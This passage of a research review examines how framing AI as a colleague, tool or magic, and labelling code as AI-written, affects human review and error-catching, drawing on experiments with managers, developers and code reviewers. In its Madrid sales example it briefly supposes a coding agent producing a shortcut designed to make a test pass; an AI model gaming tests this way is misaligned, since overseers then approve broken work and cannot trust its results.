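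The researchers' calculation may also exaggerate the drop. Their model assumes that the human-employee label has the same effect at both kinds of company, and it uses both the tool and human groups to estimate how managers at companies with AI on the chart normally perform. In the tool group, those managers scored 0.05 lower than managers elsewhere, but the model puts the gap at only 0.025 because they did comparatively well in the human group. A comparison with the tool group alone would give a drop in F1 of roughly 0.05 instead of 0.07, and a shift in responsibility of about 5 points instead of 9. These estimates are rough because they use rounded averages, and the F1 estimate doesn't adjust for managers' scores on a short test in the first survey.

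That assumption also undermines the paper's formal comparison between AI and human employees. The comparison uses the same model as the main analysis with a different reference group, so it gives exactly the same estimates for the difference between companies and is not additional evidence.

The researchers also did not randomise which companies had AI on their charts. Managers at those companies were more likely than other managers to say that their company presents AI as a teammate (51% against 24%), but also that it presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%) and discourages people from using it (18% against 9%). Large companies may well send mixed messages. It is also possible that some respondents say yes to most questions, and that the label affects people who answer surveys carelessly more than people who really have AI colleagues.

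Of the 813 managers, 100 have no F1 score. The paper treats the score as missing for anyone who flagged nothing, which excludes some of the worst overseers. The label made little difference to how many managers failed to submit a review, so the missing scores probably didn't cause the drop.

### 16%, 17% or 18%

The March 2026 draft reports that the AI-employee label reduced error catching by 16%. That figure is the fall in F1 (by 0.069, from 0.44), which also counts false alarms. Recall, which measures error catching more directly, fell by about 19%. Heil gives 17% from the newer version, and BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a notice of an article in *Harvard Business Review*, gives 18%. These figures most likely come from different versions of the analysis.

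Leaving out the subgroup is a much bigger problem than a difference of two percentage points. BCG's notice says that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, repeats the figure as a finding about people in general. A summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, including Wiles, also says without qualification that the framing can reduce review quality. None of the three indicates that the average effect was practically zero.

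The March draft, headed "preliminary", dates the experiment to January 2025. That year is almost certainly wrong, because the registration gives January 2026 and the university's ethics approval dates from December 2025. The paper had been retitled by July, and again by November. According to Heil, the newer version still finds no significant average effect on error catching and requests for further review 22 points higher at companies with AI on the org chart.

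### From budgets to code

No developers took part in this experiment, and nobody reviewed code. The managers looked for errors they could find by reading, such as a budget that contradicted its own spreadsheet. A developer can also run tests, but may need to catch a silent defect that contradicts nothing in the file, such as the fixed hour in the Madrid sales program.

The managers also knew ALEX-3 only from a paragraph of text, whereas developers may have months of experience with their agent.

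Some developers, however, may resemble the managers who were affected. If a team assigns tasks to an agent by name and receives pull requests from it, the agent has a place in the team even if it isn't on an org chart. If Wiles's argument about credibility is right, colleague framing should affect such a team more than one that uses the same agent as a command-line program. That prediction is separate from whether reviewers treat code differently when they believe AI wrote it.

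### Working after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. They had 42 students look for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. The researchers blurred each image except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, which let them measure how much of each board the student had uncovered.

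One group worked alone, and the other worked in a team with Panda, a robot arm that supposedly inspected the boards first and marked the defects. The researchers had prepared the marks themselves. They marked all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the experiment but left out 5 of the 24 in the last.

Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while Panda's teammates found 3.3. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on the boards and uncovered similar areas. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students in the team looked at the defects without properly taking them in. If the same thing happens in code review, it would not show up in a record that a developer opened every file and spent half an hour on them.

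This agrees with Wiles and colleagues that people may catch less when they share work with a machine. But it doesn't support their explanation, because the two groups of students felt similarly responsible for the task. (With 42 people and a single question about responsibility, the study could have missed a moderate difference.)

The Panda experiment is also weak evidence about colleague framing. It compared working with a robot to working alone, so it didn't test whether people check errors less carefully when the robot is called a "teammate" rather than a "tool". Participants who worked with Panda had also just seen it mark 72 defects correctly, so the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found in their flight simulation could explain the result without any feeling of teamwork.

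The result also calls for caution because students signed up for one of two studies with different titles, so the groups may have differed from the start. The reported p-value is 0.029, but the test statistic of −1.83 corresponds to about 0.07 in an ordinary two-sided test. Cymek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags alone, with a human or with a robot, and researchers found no difference in performance.

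Research on pairs of humans suggests that people's effort depends on their partner's record. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier studies found no social loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner can make people try harder. If this carries over to coding agents, it would fit Zakharov and colleagues' suggestion that developers over-rely on an AI presented as an expert but not on one presented as a junior.

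### Human-like AI that people trusted less

Two other experiments complicate the idea that making an AI seem human leads people to accept its work.

Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, had 750 online participants act as recruiters and decide which students to invite to interview. They received recommendations from an AI with a human-like, robot-like or generic identity. Participants followed the human-like AI less, contrary to the hypothesis that they would follow it more.

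This result does not necessarily contradict Wiles and colleagues, because it measures how often people agreed with an AI, whereas theirs measures how many of its errors people caught. Someone who agrees less with an AI may not catch more of its errors. The model behind the recommendations was about 83% accurate, so a person who rejected its advice at random would mostly reject good advice. This experiment also gave the AI a human-like appearance, whereas Wiles and colleagues gave it a job, a manager and a place on the organisation chart.

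"Framing bias" in the study's title refers to how the AI worded its recommendations. For instance, the same odds can be described as a 90% chance of hiring someone worse than this candidate or a 10% chance of hiring someone as good or better. The wording had no significant effect on people's decisions. This result is not evidence about whether thinking of an AI as a tool or a colleague matters.

In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues showed American adults without specialist knowledge of AI one of three short videos about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). The videos presented the models as machines, by explaining how they generate text, as tools for particular tasks, or as companions with intentions of their own. A fourth group saw no video. All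 470 participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

On a seven-point scale, people who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference was clear for thinking and emotion, but almost nobody in any group thought language models get tired. A few minutes of video can therefore change what people believe about an AI's mind, at least for a short time.

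People who watched the companion video believed the AI had more of a mind, but they did not trust it more. Their trust in the models' output averaged 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for people who watched the tool video. If colleague framing does weaken checking, the reason may not be that people think the AI's work is better. Wiles similarly thinks her managers stopped seeing it as their job to check the AI's work, without necessarily being impressed by that work.

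Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. People answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer said people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said diving there was completely banned.

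People who had seen the machine video were less likely to go along with answers that contradicted themselves. This experiment is probably the closest of the three to the task Wiles gave her managers, since a contradiction in an answer is much like a budget that disagrees with its spreadsheet. But the video that helped explained how language models work, while the tool video described what they are good for. None of the videos told people that they were responsible for the output, so the experiments did not test plain-tool framing in that sense.

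## What happens when an AI is seen as magic

The machine video that Chen and colleagues showed people explained how language models work. Magic framing treats that explanation as unnecessary.

A developer who sees an agent as magic might check its output less for two reasons. Inspection may seem pointless if the developer believes they could never follow the agent's work. Success at one task may also raise their expectations for all the others. For example, an agent that quickly builds an attractive web page may not handle time zones correctly, but a developer who has no idea how it built the page won't know where its abilities end.

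The first reason rests on a confusion between the model and the code it writes. Even experts struggle to explain why a language model produces a particular output, but a coding agent produces ordinary code. The fixed hour in the Madrid sales program may be a single line, and anyone who knows about daylight saving can see what is wrong with it without understanding the model that wrote it.

Researchers do not seem to have tested either idea on developers. The research on magical beliefs is about consumers, and the studies in which developers misjudged their work with AI did not cover those beliefs.

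### Who finds AI magical

The seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives surveyed for the paper at a European insurance company said they would target AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

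The first compared 27 countries. In the other six, people took a multiple-choice quiz about AI and answered questions about their willingness to use it, or about how often they already had. The last column shows how their answers changed with each extra correct answer on the quiz:

| Study | People | Measure | Quiz length | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 students | Would use AI for writing assignments (1–5) | 25 | −0.05 |
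| 3 | 401 online workers | Past use of AI tools (1–5) | 17 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Prefer AI to a human for five tasks (1–7) | 25 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI (1–7) | 17 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Prefer AI to a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | 25 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 panel members, tasks that seem to need human qualities | Prefer AI to a human (1–7) | 17 | −0.12 |
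| 7 | Same panel, other tasks | Prefer AI to a human (1–7) | 17 | +0.08 |

These effects are modest. In Study 4, the gap between one standard deviation below the average score and one above it was about nine questions, which corresponds to a difference of 0.9 points on the seven-point scale.

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to people seeing AI as magical. In Study 4, people rated seven statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and those with lower quiz scores agreed more. Seeing AI as magical accounted for somewhere between a tenth and three tenths of the link, going by the paper's interval. The link was weaker in Study 5, but a path from seeing AI as magical to feeling awe accounted for at least half of it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to know less about AI or to find it magical, so some other difference between participants could explain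 the link.

People with lower scores in Study 5 also rated AI as less capable and feared it more, so they do not seem to have taken "magical" to mean that AI never fails. This is a problem for the idea that seeing AI as magical makes people complacent, because someone can be in awe of a system and still doubt its answers.

The link was also weaker in Study 6 for tasks that people saw as more objective. Study 7 used ten pairs of tasks from the same fields, such as writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts for a news outlet. People who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks like the editorial, while people who knew more were keener on it for tasks like the fact-checking. Programming is probably closer to fact-checking, since it seems to involve logic and computation more than humour or emotion. If so, there is little reason to expect the pattern in Study 4 to hold for coding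 agents.

A bigger obstacle to applying these results to oversight is that they measure willingness to use AI, not failure to detect its errors. A developer who is delighted to use an agent can still read every line it writes. The participants were consumers and students, and none of them reviewed AI output that contained mistakes.

Study 2 came closest to measuring whether people check AI output. Students chose from five options, ranging from not using AI at all to submitting its essay "as written". The fourth was to let the AI write the essay but check the facts. Students with lower scores chose options with more AI use on average, but the average can't show whether they were more willing to skip the fact check or just more willing to use AI for ideas.

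Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition*, measured belief in AI output more directly. They gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would behave as investors, supposedly from an AI, astrology and a personality test. People who believed the astrology prediction also tended to believe the AI's, as did people with more paranormal beliefs. A 40-point difference in paranormal belief, on an 80-point range, was associated with rating the AI's prediction about 0.8 points higher out of seven. A more analytical thinking style made no clear difference.

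This fits the suspicion that some people treat AI as an oracle. But some participants may give high ratings to everything, and none of them could check a prediction about their own future. Developers usually have some way to check an agent's output, though they may not use it.

### Enchanted determinism and the spark icon

*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020), whose argument concerns the companies that sell AI, criticises a way of talking about deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. In this talk, AI is magical because science can't yet explain how it works so well, and deterministic because it reliably finds patterns that reveal people's identities, emotions and characters.

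The lack of an explanation for how a method reached its answer is normally a reason to doubt the answer, but enchanted determinism makes it part of the appeal. In *Smoke & Mirrors*, the legal scholars Thomasen and Kellen (2025) describe the critique as being about responsibility, because companies can use claims of magic to avoid legal or moral blame for what their systems do.

A developer could use the same excuse, since saying the agent did something inexplicable sounds better than admitting they didn't open the date code. If magical beliefs work this way, they would make inspection seem futile and also weaken felt responsibility, the first link in the chain from belief to detection. However, this extends an argument about AI companies to their customers, and nobody has measured the effect.

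In *(Un)making AI Magic*, design researchers Lupetti and Murray-Rust (2024) list AI products with names like Magical and Magician, and argue that such language makes people more likely to misjudge how far to trust a system. From 52 student design projects, they drew seven principles that add to or reduce the sense of magic. They don't want designers to remove all the magic, and suggest that AI products could be enchanting without deceiving anyone, just as audiences enjoy cartoons without believing that the characters think.

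*Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collects 90 examples of new AI features from 53 apps and other software. The most common symbol was a spark, often with the purple gradients that people associate with magic. Most icons show what a feature does, but a spark suggests only that something wonderful will happen. Beignon and colleagues argue that people find it harder to criticise a result when they were never promised anything specific.

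They also argue that seeing a product as magic distracts people from its weaknesses. The search engine Qwant offers a "flash" AI answer that appears long after the ordinary web results. Users can see that this is slow if they think of the feature as a machine, but if they think of it as magic, they don't know how long it should take.

Beignon and colleagues also suggest that seeing AI as magic prepares people for bad results, because when a spell fails, people try again with slightly different words. With a coding agent, this could be worse than blind faith. A developer who rewords the request until the February total looks right has responded to the error without finding its cause, so the July total may still be wrong.

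These findings are interpretations of interfaces. Neither study measured whether a spark icon changes how carefully people check AI output. Beignon and colleagues drew their examples largely from everyday apps they and their contacts use, and they were mainly concerned with the environmental harm of pushing people towards AI.

### Help that was not there

Expectations of AI are easier to study than a sense of magic. Researchers have studied them with a placebo, telling people that an AI was helping them when there was no AI.

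In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues had people unscramble words online. In one experiment, 75 people whose data the researchers kept did 40 puzzles without help and 40 with what they were told was an AI that read their stress through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty to suit them. All the puzzles were in fact equally difficult.

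| | Without AI | With sham AI |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles people expected to solve, out of 40 | 21.1 | 24.4 |
| Puzzles they solved | 24.3 | 24.5 |

People expected to solve about three more puzzles with the sham AI, but their performance was practically the same. Their predictions were about right on average with the AI and too low without it, so the sham AI didn't make them overconfident. Even after finishing, though, they rated their performance higher for the round with the AI, which should worry an overseer.

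An earlier experiment by the same team gives reason to doubt that mystery explains this. It compared the webcam AI with a simpler one that supposedly made the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after successes. Only the simpler, easily understood AI clearly raised expectations, and neither changed how many puzzles people solved.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, did find a small improvement in performance. Participants identified letters that flashed on a screen, and they were 7 milliseconds faster and 0.7 percentage points more accurate when a sham AI was switched on. The researchers had told half of them that the system was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse, but participants tended to expect an improvement whichever description they read. The speed advantage was no larger among people who believed the story, which makes it harder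 to attribute to belief.

In the most recent of these experiments, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) told 28 students that AI was steadying their mouse cursor. The students expected to do better, but their speed, accuracy, and ratings of the workload and the mouse did not change. With so few people, the study would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues found.

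The label "AI" tends to raise people's expectations but does little for their performance. These experiments show that feeling helped is poor evidence of having been helped. They can't show whether high expectations make people worse at finding errors, because participants did the task themselves and the imaginary AI never gave them work that might be wrong.

### Developers who misjudged the help

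Two well-known studies found a similar gap among people who write code, though both are now out of date on what AI can do.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, by Perry and colleagues, found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study predates coding agents.

The research organisation METR ran a trial in early 2025 in which sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

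Developers sometimes underrate AI, however. In a trial of GitHub's Copilot, freelancers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster with the assistant but estimated their gain at only about 35%. Developers in the other trial had slowed down, yet both groups reported a moderate improvement. This suggests that developers' estimates are only weakly related to how much their speed actually changed. They may have been reporting their general beliefs about AI rather than what had just happened.

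The slowdown result is out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals include no change. These figures probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. One compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models probably do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

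Developers' own reports of how much AI helps them remain more positive than measurements. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found more positive results when researchers asked developers about their productivity than when they measured it objectively. In May 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* points out that METR's own researchers reported the smallest gains of any group. They know well how unreliable such estimates are, but they may also do work that AI helps with less.

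Magical thinking could explain all this, but so could more ordinary causes of misplaced confidence. Someone who believes that AI simply works would expect fast, secure code, and might keep believing in it after getting something else. But code that an AI has formatted neatly also looks finished. Work that takes less effort can feel as if it takes less time, and developers may not count the minutes they spend waiting for an answer or tidying it up.

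The developers in METR's first trial were experts working on familiar code, which made them particularly unlikely to see AI as magic, yet they still misjudged it. The trial also concerned speed, so a developer who misjudged how long the work took may still have caught every bug. To link magical beliefs to oversight, researchers would have to measure the beliefs first, perhaps with the statements that Tully and colleagues used, and then count how many planted errors each developer found.

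### Vibe coding

Vibe coding is the working practice closest to seeing AI as magic. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named it, and Huang and colleagues quote his advice to "forget that the code even exists". They argue that trust in the AI is central to the practice, and that vibe coders often skip manual review because it spoils the mood.

Developers can vibe code without believing that AI is magic. Someone who builds a throwaway page for a friend's birthday may know exactly how such code tends to fail and not care. Many people who use AI to write software do not vibe code. Huang and colleagues cite another study in which 75% of participants said they read every line of AI-generated code, though the true share is probably lower.

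People who vibe code don't necessarily skip all checks either. The questionnaire in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a study of vibe coding and experience, has one item about running AI-generated code without checking it and another about testing or reviewing it carefully. A third item is about the feeling that "everything just works". That feeling is nearly a definition of magic framing, although a person may agree with the item just because their recent work went well.

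Vibe coders do have errors to catch. For *FlowCheck* (2026), researchers used three AI systems to build four small web applications, including a shop with promo codes and a scheduler for workshop speakers. They gave every system the same requests in four stages, from a first version to later changes, and compared each result with expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and at least one from every system.

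There is plenty of advice on avoiding such failures but little evidence that it works. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' writing, found that the safeguards its sources named most often were testing and human review. Some sources had evaluated whole tools that include a safeguard, but the safeguard's own effect remains uncertain. Twenty sources gave guidance on when not to vibe code, but none had tested it.

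### When ignoring the code is reasonable

A vibe coder could reasonably reply that developers already rely on things they never inspect. Developers almost never read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and nobody accuses them of believing in magic. On this view, if the sales report gives the right total for every month, the shop has no reason to care how the date code works.

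The reply is right about some software. *FlowCheck* found failures by defining what each application should do and then checking whether it did. This is also the natural approach for people who can't read code. A careful person who tests software this way may well catch more failures than a tired developer who scrolls through every line.

The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks, though. People have already used a popular compiler on vast numbers of programs, so a new user benefits from that testing. An agent's date code is new, and the shop in Madrid may be the first to run it. The shop also has to repeat its checks whenever the agent changes something, since the change can break what worked before.

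Checking outcomes also requires someone who can recognise a wrong one, and a login page looks the same whether or not passwords are stored safely. Mistakes must do little harm when developers discover them by trying things out, which rules out experiments on the live order database.

Even when all these conditions hold, someone must choose what to test. A person who tests the sales report with one order from February and one from July will catch the fixed hour without opening the file. But they would think to include July only if they knew that date code often fails when the clocks change. Ignoring the code is therefore reasonable for someone who has a good idea of how the software might fail, but seeing the AI as magic leads people to think they don't need that knowledge.

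## How a label saying "AI wrote this" changes code review

Even reviewers who open the code may read it differently after learning that an AI wrote it. Real pull requests from agents and humans may also differ in quality, so experiments can isolate the label's effect by changing only the label on the same code.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) covers 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects, and 137 of them require contributors to disclose their use of AI. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes one project, Spec Kit, as saying that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". This reasoning assumes that reviewers who see a label will adjust their scrutiny, and that the adjustment will help.

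Reviewers expect to be stricter with pull requests they think AI wrote. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about pull requests they perceive as human-written and AI-written. About 65% said they start with less trust in the AI-written ones, and 61% said they require more evidence. If they were still unsure, 44% would block approval of an AI-written pull request, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

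*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports an even larger gap for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. If a refactoring had passed the automatic checks, 52% of respondents were willing to accept it from a human without further explanation, but only 20% from an AI. However, the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about further *human* explanation, so the paper treats these gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship. Experiments have found much smaller effects.

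### Longer looks at the same code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. The code came from popular open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, so humans had written it. The researchers planted faults, such as a wrong variable or function call.

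Each participant saw two files with parts labelled as AI-generated and two files without labels. The researchers rotated the labels, so each of these parts was labelled for some participants and unlabelled for others. The label named a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers asked participants to imagine that their company allowed the tool as long as developers labelled its output, which made unlabelled code look human-written.

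A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one point, defined in this study as more than 200 milliseconds. A saccade is the quick jump from one fixation to the next. Adding up the fixations on a piece of code shows how long someone looked at it. Khojah and colleagues used saccade length to measure thoroughness, since short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming.

Reviewers looked at code for longer when it was labeled as AI-written. The estimated effect was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 0.09 to 0.56), which taken alone corresponds to about 40% more looking time, but the effect varied with the code. Very short pieces got almost no extra looking time. A six-line piece with nested conditions normally took about 15 seconds, and the label added 5. The label added 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line piece.

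The length of saccades did not change (estimate 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. That seems too strong. Reading a function twice at the same pace produces saccades of the same length as reading it once, but most people would consider two readings more thorough than one.

The bigger gap is that the researchers did not score whether anyone found the planted faults, and they told participants in advance that they would not assess performance. Longer looks might help reviewers find faults. Khojah and colleagues cite work by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked at faulty code for longer tended to find more bugs. But the students who worked with the robot Panda missed more defects even though they spent no less time looking.

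The label also came with highlighting and a prompt, which the unlabelled code lacked. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth to check whether the code did what the prompt asked. A highlighted note from a human colleague explaining the code's purpose might have held their attention just as long.

### Looking for different mistakes

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code the same way. The other 12 had changed what they looked for, depending on what they thought AI gets wrong. People who trusted AI more expected sound logic but poor style, so they concentrated on readability and consistency, while people who trusted it less concentrated on the logic.

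This may matter more for oversight than the extra seconds. Suppose a reviewer of the Madrid sales code expects an AI to get dates right but choose bad variable names. The label could lead that reviewer to spend another 15 seconds on the names and still miss the fixed hour.

One game developer described a more useful effect. In this developer's view, a human who writes strangely complex code probably had a reason to, but strange code from an AI "immediately jumps out". A reviewer who thinks this way might be quicker to question a shortcut.

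### No penalty at Microsoft

*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that measured reviewers' opinions instead of their gaze. In October and November 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four short pieces of code, for 1,788 reviews in total. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs.

Each piece of code had a fictional author, who was either a Level 1 Engineer, the most junior level, or a Principal Engineer. The commit message, a note describing the change, ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". The researchers assigned titles and sentences at random, so the same code could be presented as the work of a junior engineer who had used AI or a principal engineer who had not.

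Disclosed AI use had no detectable effect on any outcome. The estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was −0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to 0.061.

Job titles did make a difference. Reviewers rated principals 0.178 standard deviations more competent than juniors. They also rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior.

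Butler and colleagues did not check whether each person noticed the AI disclosure, which had no badge or icon highlighting it. Some people clearly did. When the author had used AI, 28 of the 238 reviews with written feedback mentioned it, compared with 7 of 236 when the author had not.

The engineers may not have taken in the job titles reliably either. When the researchers asked for the author's level, only 48.1% of answers matched the title on the screen. Butler and colleagues think people answered with their own judgment of the author's ability. The question's wording probably also contributed, since it directed people to the commit message and the title was in a header above it.

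This experiment also does not show whether disclosing AI authorship affects error detection, because its outcomes did not include how many planted bugs reviewers found. The researchers did count comments, and the disclosure did not affect the number. Some reviewers left no comments even on code with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one.

Four of the seven researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and the team did not register its analysis in advance. Still, the sample is large, and the same reviewers did respond to job titles, so they were not ignoring everything about the code's author.

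### Thinking less of the engineer

The result contrasts with an experiment by Gai, Hou and Tu at a large Chinese technology company, in which 1,026 participants reviewed identical Python code. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that they rated the engineer's competence at an average of 6.18 on an 11-point scale when the engineer was said to have used AI, and 6.80 otherwise. Ratings of the code itself, which is what reviewers have to check, did not differ significantly.

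The whole penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted the company's AI tool. They lowered their ratings by 0.90 points, while reviewers who used the tool did not change theirs significantly. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code at least occasionally, so the results of the two experiments may be consistent.

How firmly the Microsoft study rules out a penalty depends on how many reviewers noticed the disclosure. Butler and colleagues estimate that the penalty at the Chinese company would be about 0.28 on their scale, well outside their interval, which ends at 0.13. But if the disclosure affects only reviewers who notice it, and half of them did, an average penalty of 0.13 would mean a penalty of 0.26 among those who noticed. The Microsoft result therefore excludes a penalty of 0.28 in that group only if at least about 46% of reviewers noticed the disclosure. That seems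 likely for a short commit message, but nobody measured it.

The penalty could also make labels less reliable. In an interview for HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, Gai warned that people required to report their AI use may lie about it. If they do, a missing label is weak evidence that a human wrote the code.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people in which Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after a similar disclosure. Trust fell even among frequent AI users, and even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading.

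These experiments covered many kinds of work, and they found a drop in trust in a person or a firm. A code reviewer has less need to rely on an impression of the author, because the reviewer can see the code, whereas a student can't easily check how a professor graded a whole class.

### When the author is a machine

Two studies from 2020 named a machine as the author. Both concerned automated repair tools, which generated bug fixes before today's language models existed.

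In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 37 students while showing them 60 small pull requests for 25 seconds each. Labels presented the author as a woman, a man or a machine, though humans had written all the code. The students accepted 84.4% of the pull requests with a woman's picture, 79.7% with a man's and 78.0% with a machine's.

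Butler and colleagues cite this as evidence that reviewers reject machine-labelled code more often. The evidence is weak, because the rates for code attributed to men and to machines differ by less than two percentage points. With about 570 decisions per label, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Most of the variation between labels comes from reviewers accepting code attributed to women more often.

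The students' written opinions of the machine were more lopsided, with 23 remarks that its code was worse and 8 that it was better. The researchers used the brain scans to compare how men and women reviewed code attributed to women or men, so the scans add no evidence about these opinions.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), ten students had up to ten minutes to review each of six bug fixes. They could browse the whole project, including its tests. The label named either a repair tool or an invented human called David Gilbert.

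The label made almost no difference to how long the students took, but it changed where they looked. They spent more time on the code if they thought a human had written it, and more on the tests if they thought a machine had. Khojah and colleagues gave their reviewers no tests, which may be one reason those reviewers spent the extra time looking at the code.

Spending more time on tests could help or hurt a review. In the Madrid example, a reviewer who reads the test closely might notice that it covers only February, but one who only confirms that it passes would accept both the fixed hour and a shortcut designed to make the test pass.

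Bertram and colleagues did score whether reviewers made the right decision. Accuracy was 0.65 with the machine label and 0.60 with the human label, which is not a significant difference. With ten people reviewing three fixes under each label, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

### Accepting wrong code

An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, provides better evidence on wrong decisions. Singh's team asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision, and varied its complexity and whether it was labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions.

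This gives some reason to doubt that looking at code for longer leads to better decisions. In the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, the label increased attention most for complex code. Developers in the study by Singh and colleagues were also more likely to accept mistakes in complex code. If the extra attention were very useful, an AI label should have prevented some of those mistakes. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and Singh and colleagues may have missed a small effect.

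Tang, Chen, Ning and colleagues had a more encouraging result in a 2024 laboratory study of 28 students. Telling students that a language model had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved some aspects of their performance. But these students had to work out what was wrong with the code in order to repair it, while a reviewer can approve code without doing so.

### Familiarity and the choice of outcome

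The experiments differ in both the role they gave the AI and what they measured:

| Experiment | Role of the AI | Outcome | Result with the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khojah and colleagues | Author of parts of a file | Gaze | Longer looks, same saccade length |
| Bertram and colleagues | Sole author | Gaze and accuracy | More time on tests, no clear change in accuracy |
| Huang, Leach and colleagues | Sole author | Acceptance | Slightly lower |
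| Singh and colleagues | Author | Acceptance of right and wrong revisions | No supported effect |
| Gai, Hou and Tu | Engineer's tool | Ratings | Lower for the engineer, not for the work |
| Butler and colleagues | Engineer's tool | Ratings and comments | No detectable effect |

Familiarity with AI may well explain why ratings of engineers fell at one company and not at the other. But people at the Chinese company chose whether to use the AI tool, and those who avoided it may already have had a low opinion of AI-assisted work. If so, getting them to use it would not necessarily change how they rate their colleagues.

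An AI label seems likely to affect how closely developers review code even when they are familiar with AI tools. Several participants in Khojah and colleagues' study based their suspicions on their own experience with these tools. A developer who uses AI every day may see nothing shameful in a colleague doing the same, but still know why the code needs a second look.

Differences in what the studies measure could explain most of the remaining disagreement. A reviewer can think just as highly of the author, look at the code for longer and still miss the bug, so results on ratings, attention and accuracy can differ without contradicting each other.

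### The AI as author or as the author's tool

In real projects, some labels name an AI as the author of the code, and others name a person who used AI to write it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes standard lines that contributors add to commit messages. "Assisted-By" makes the AI sound like a tool, while "Co-Authored-By" places it alongside the human author. Claude Code now adds a co-author line by default, according to Butler and colleagues.

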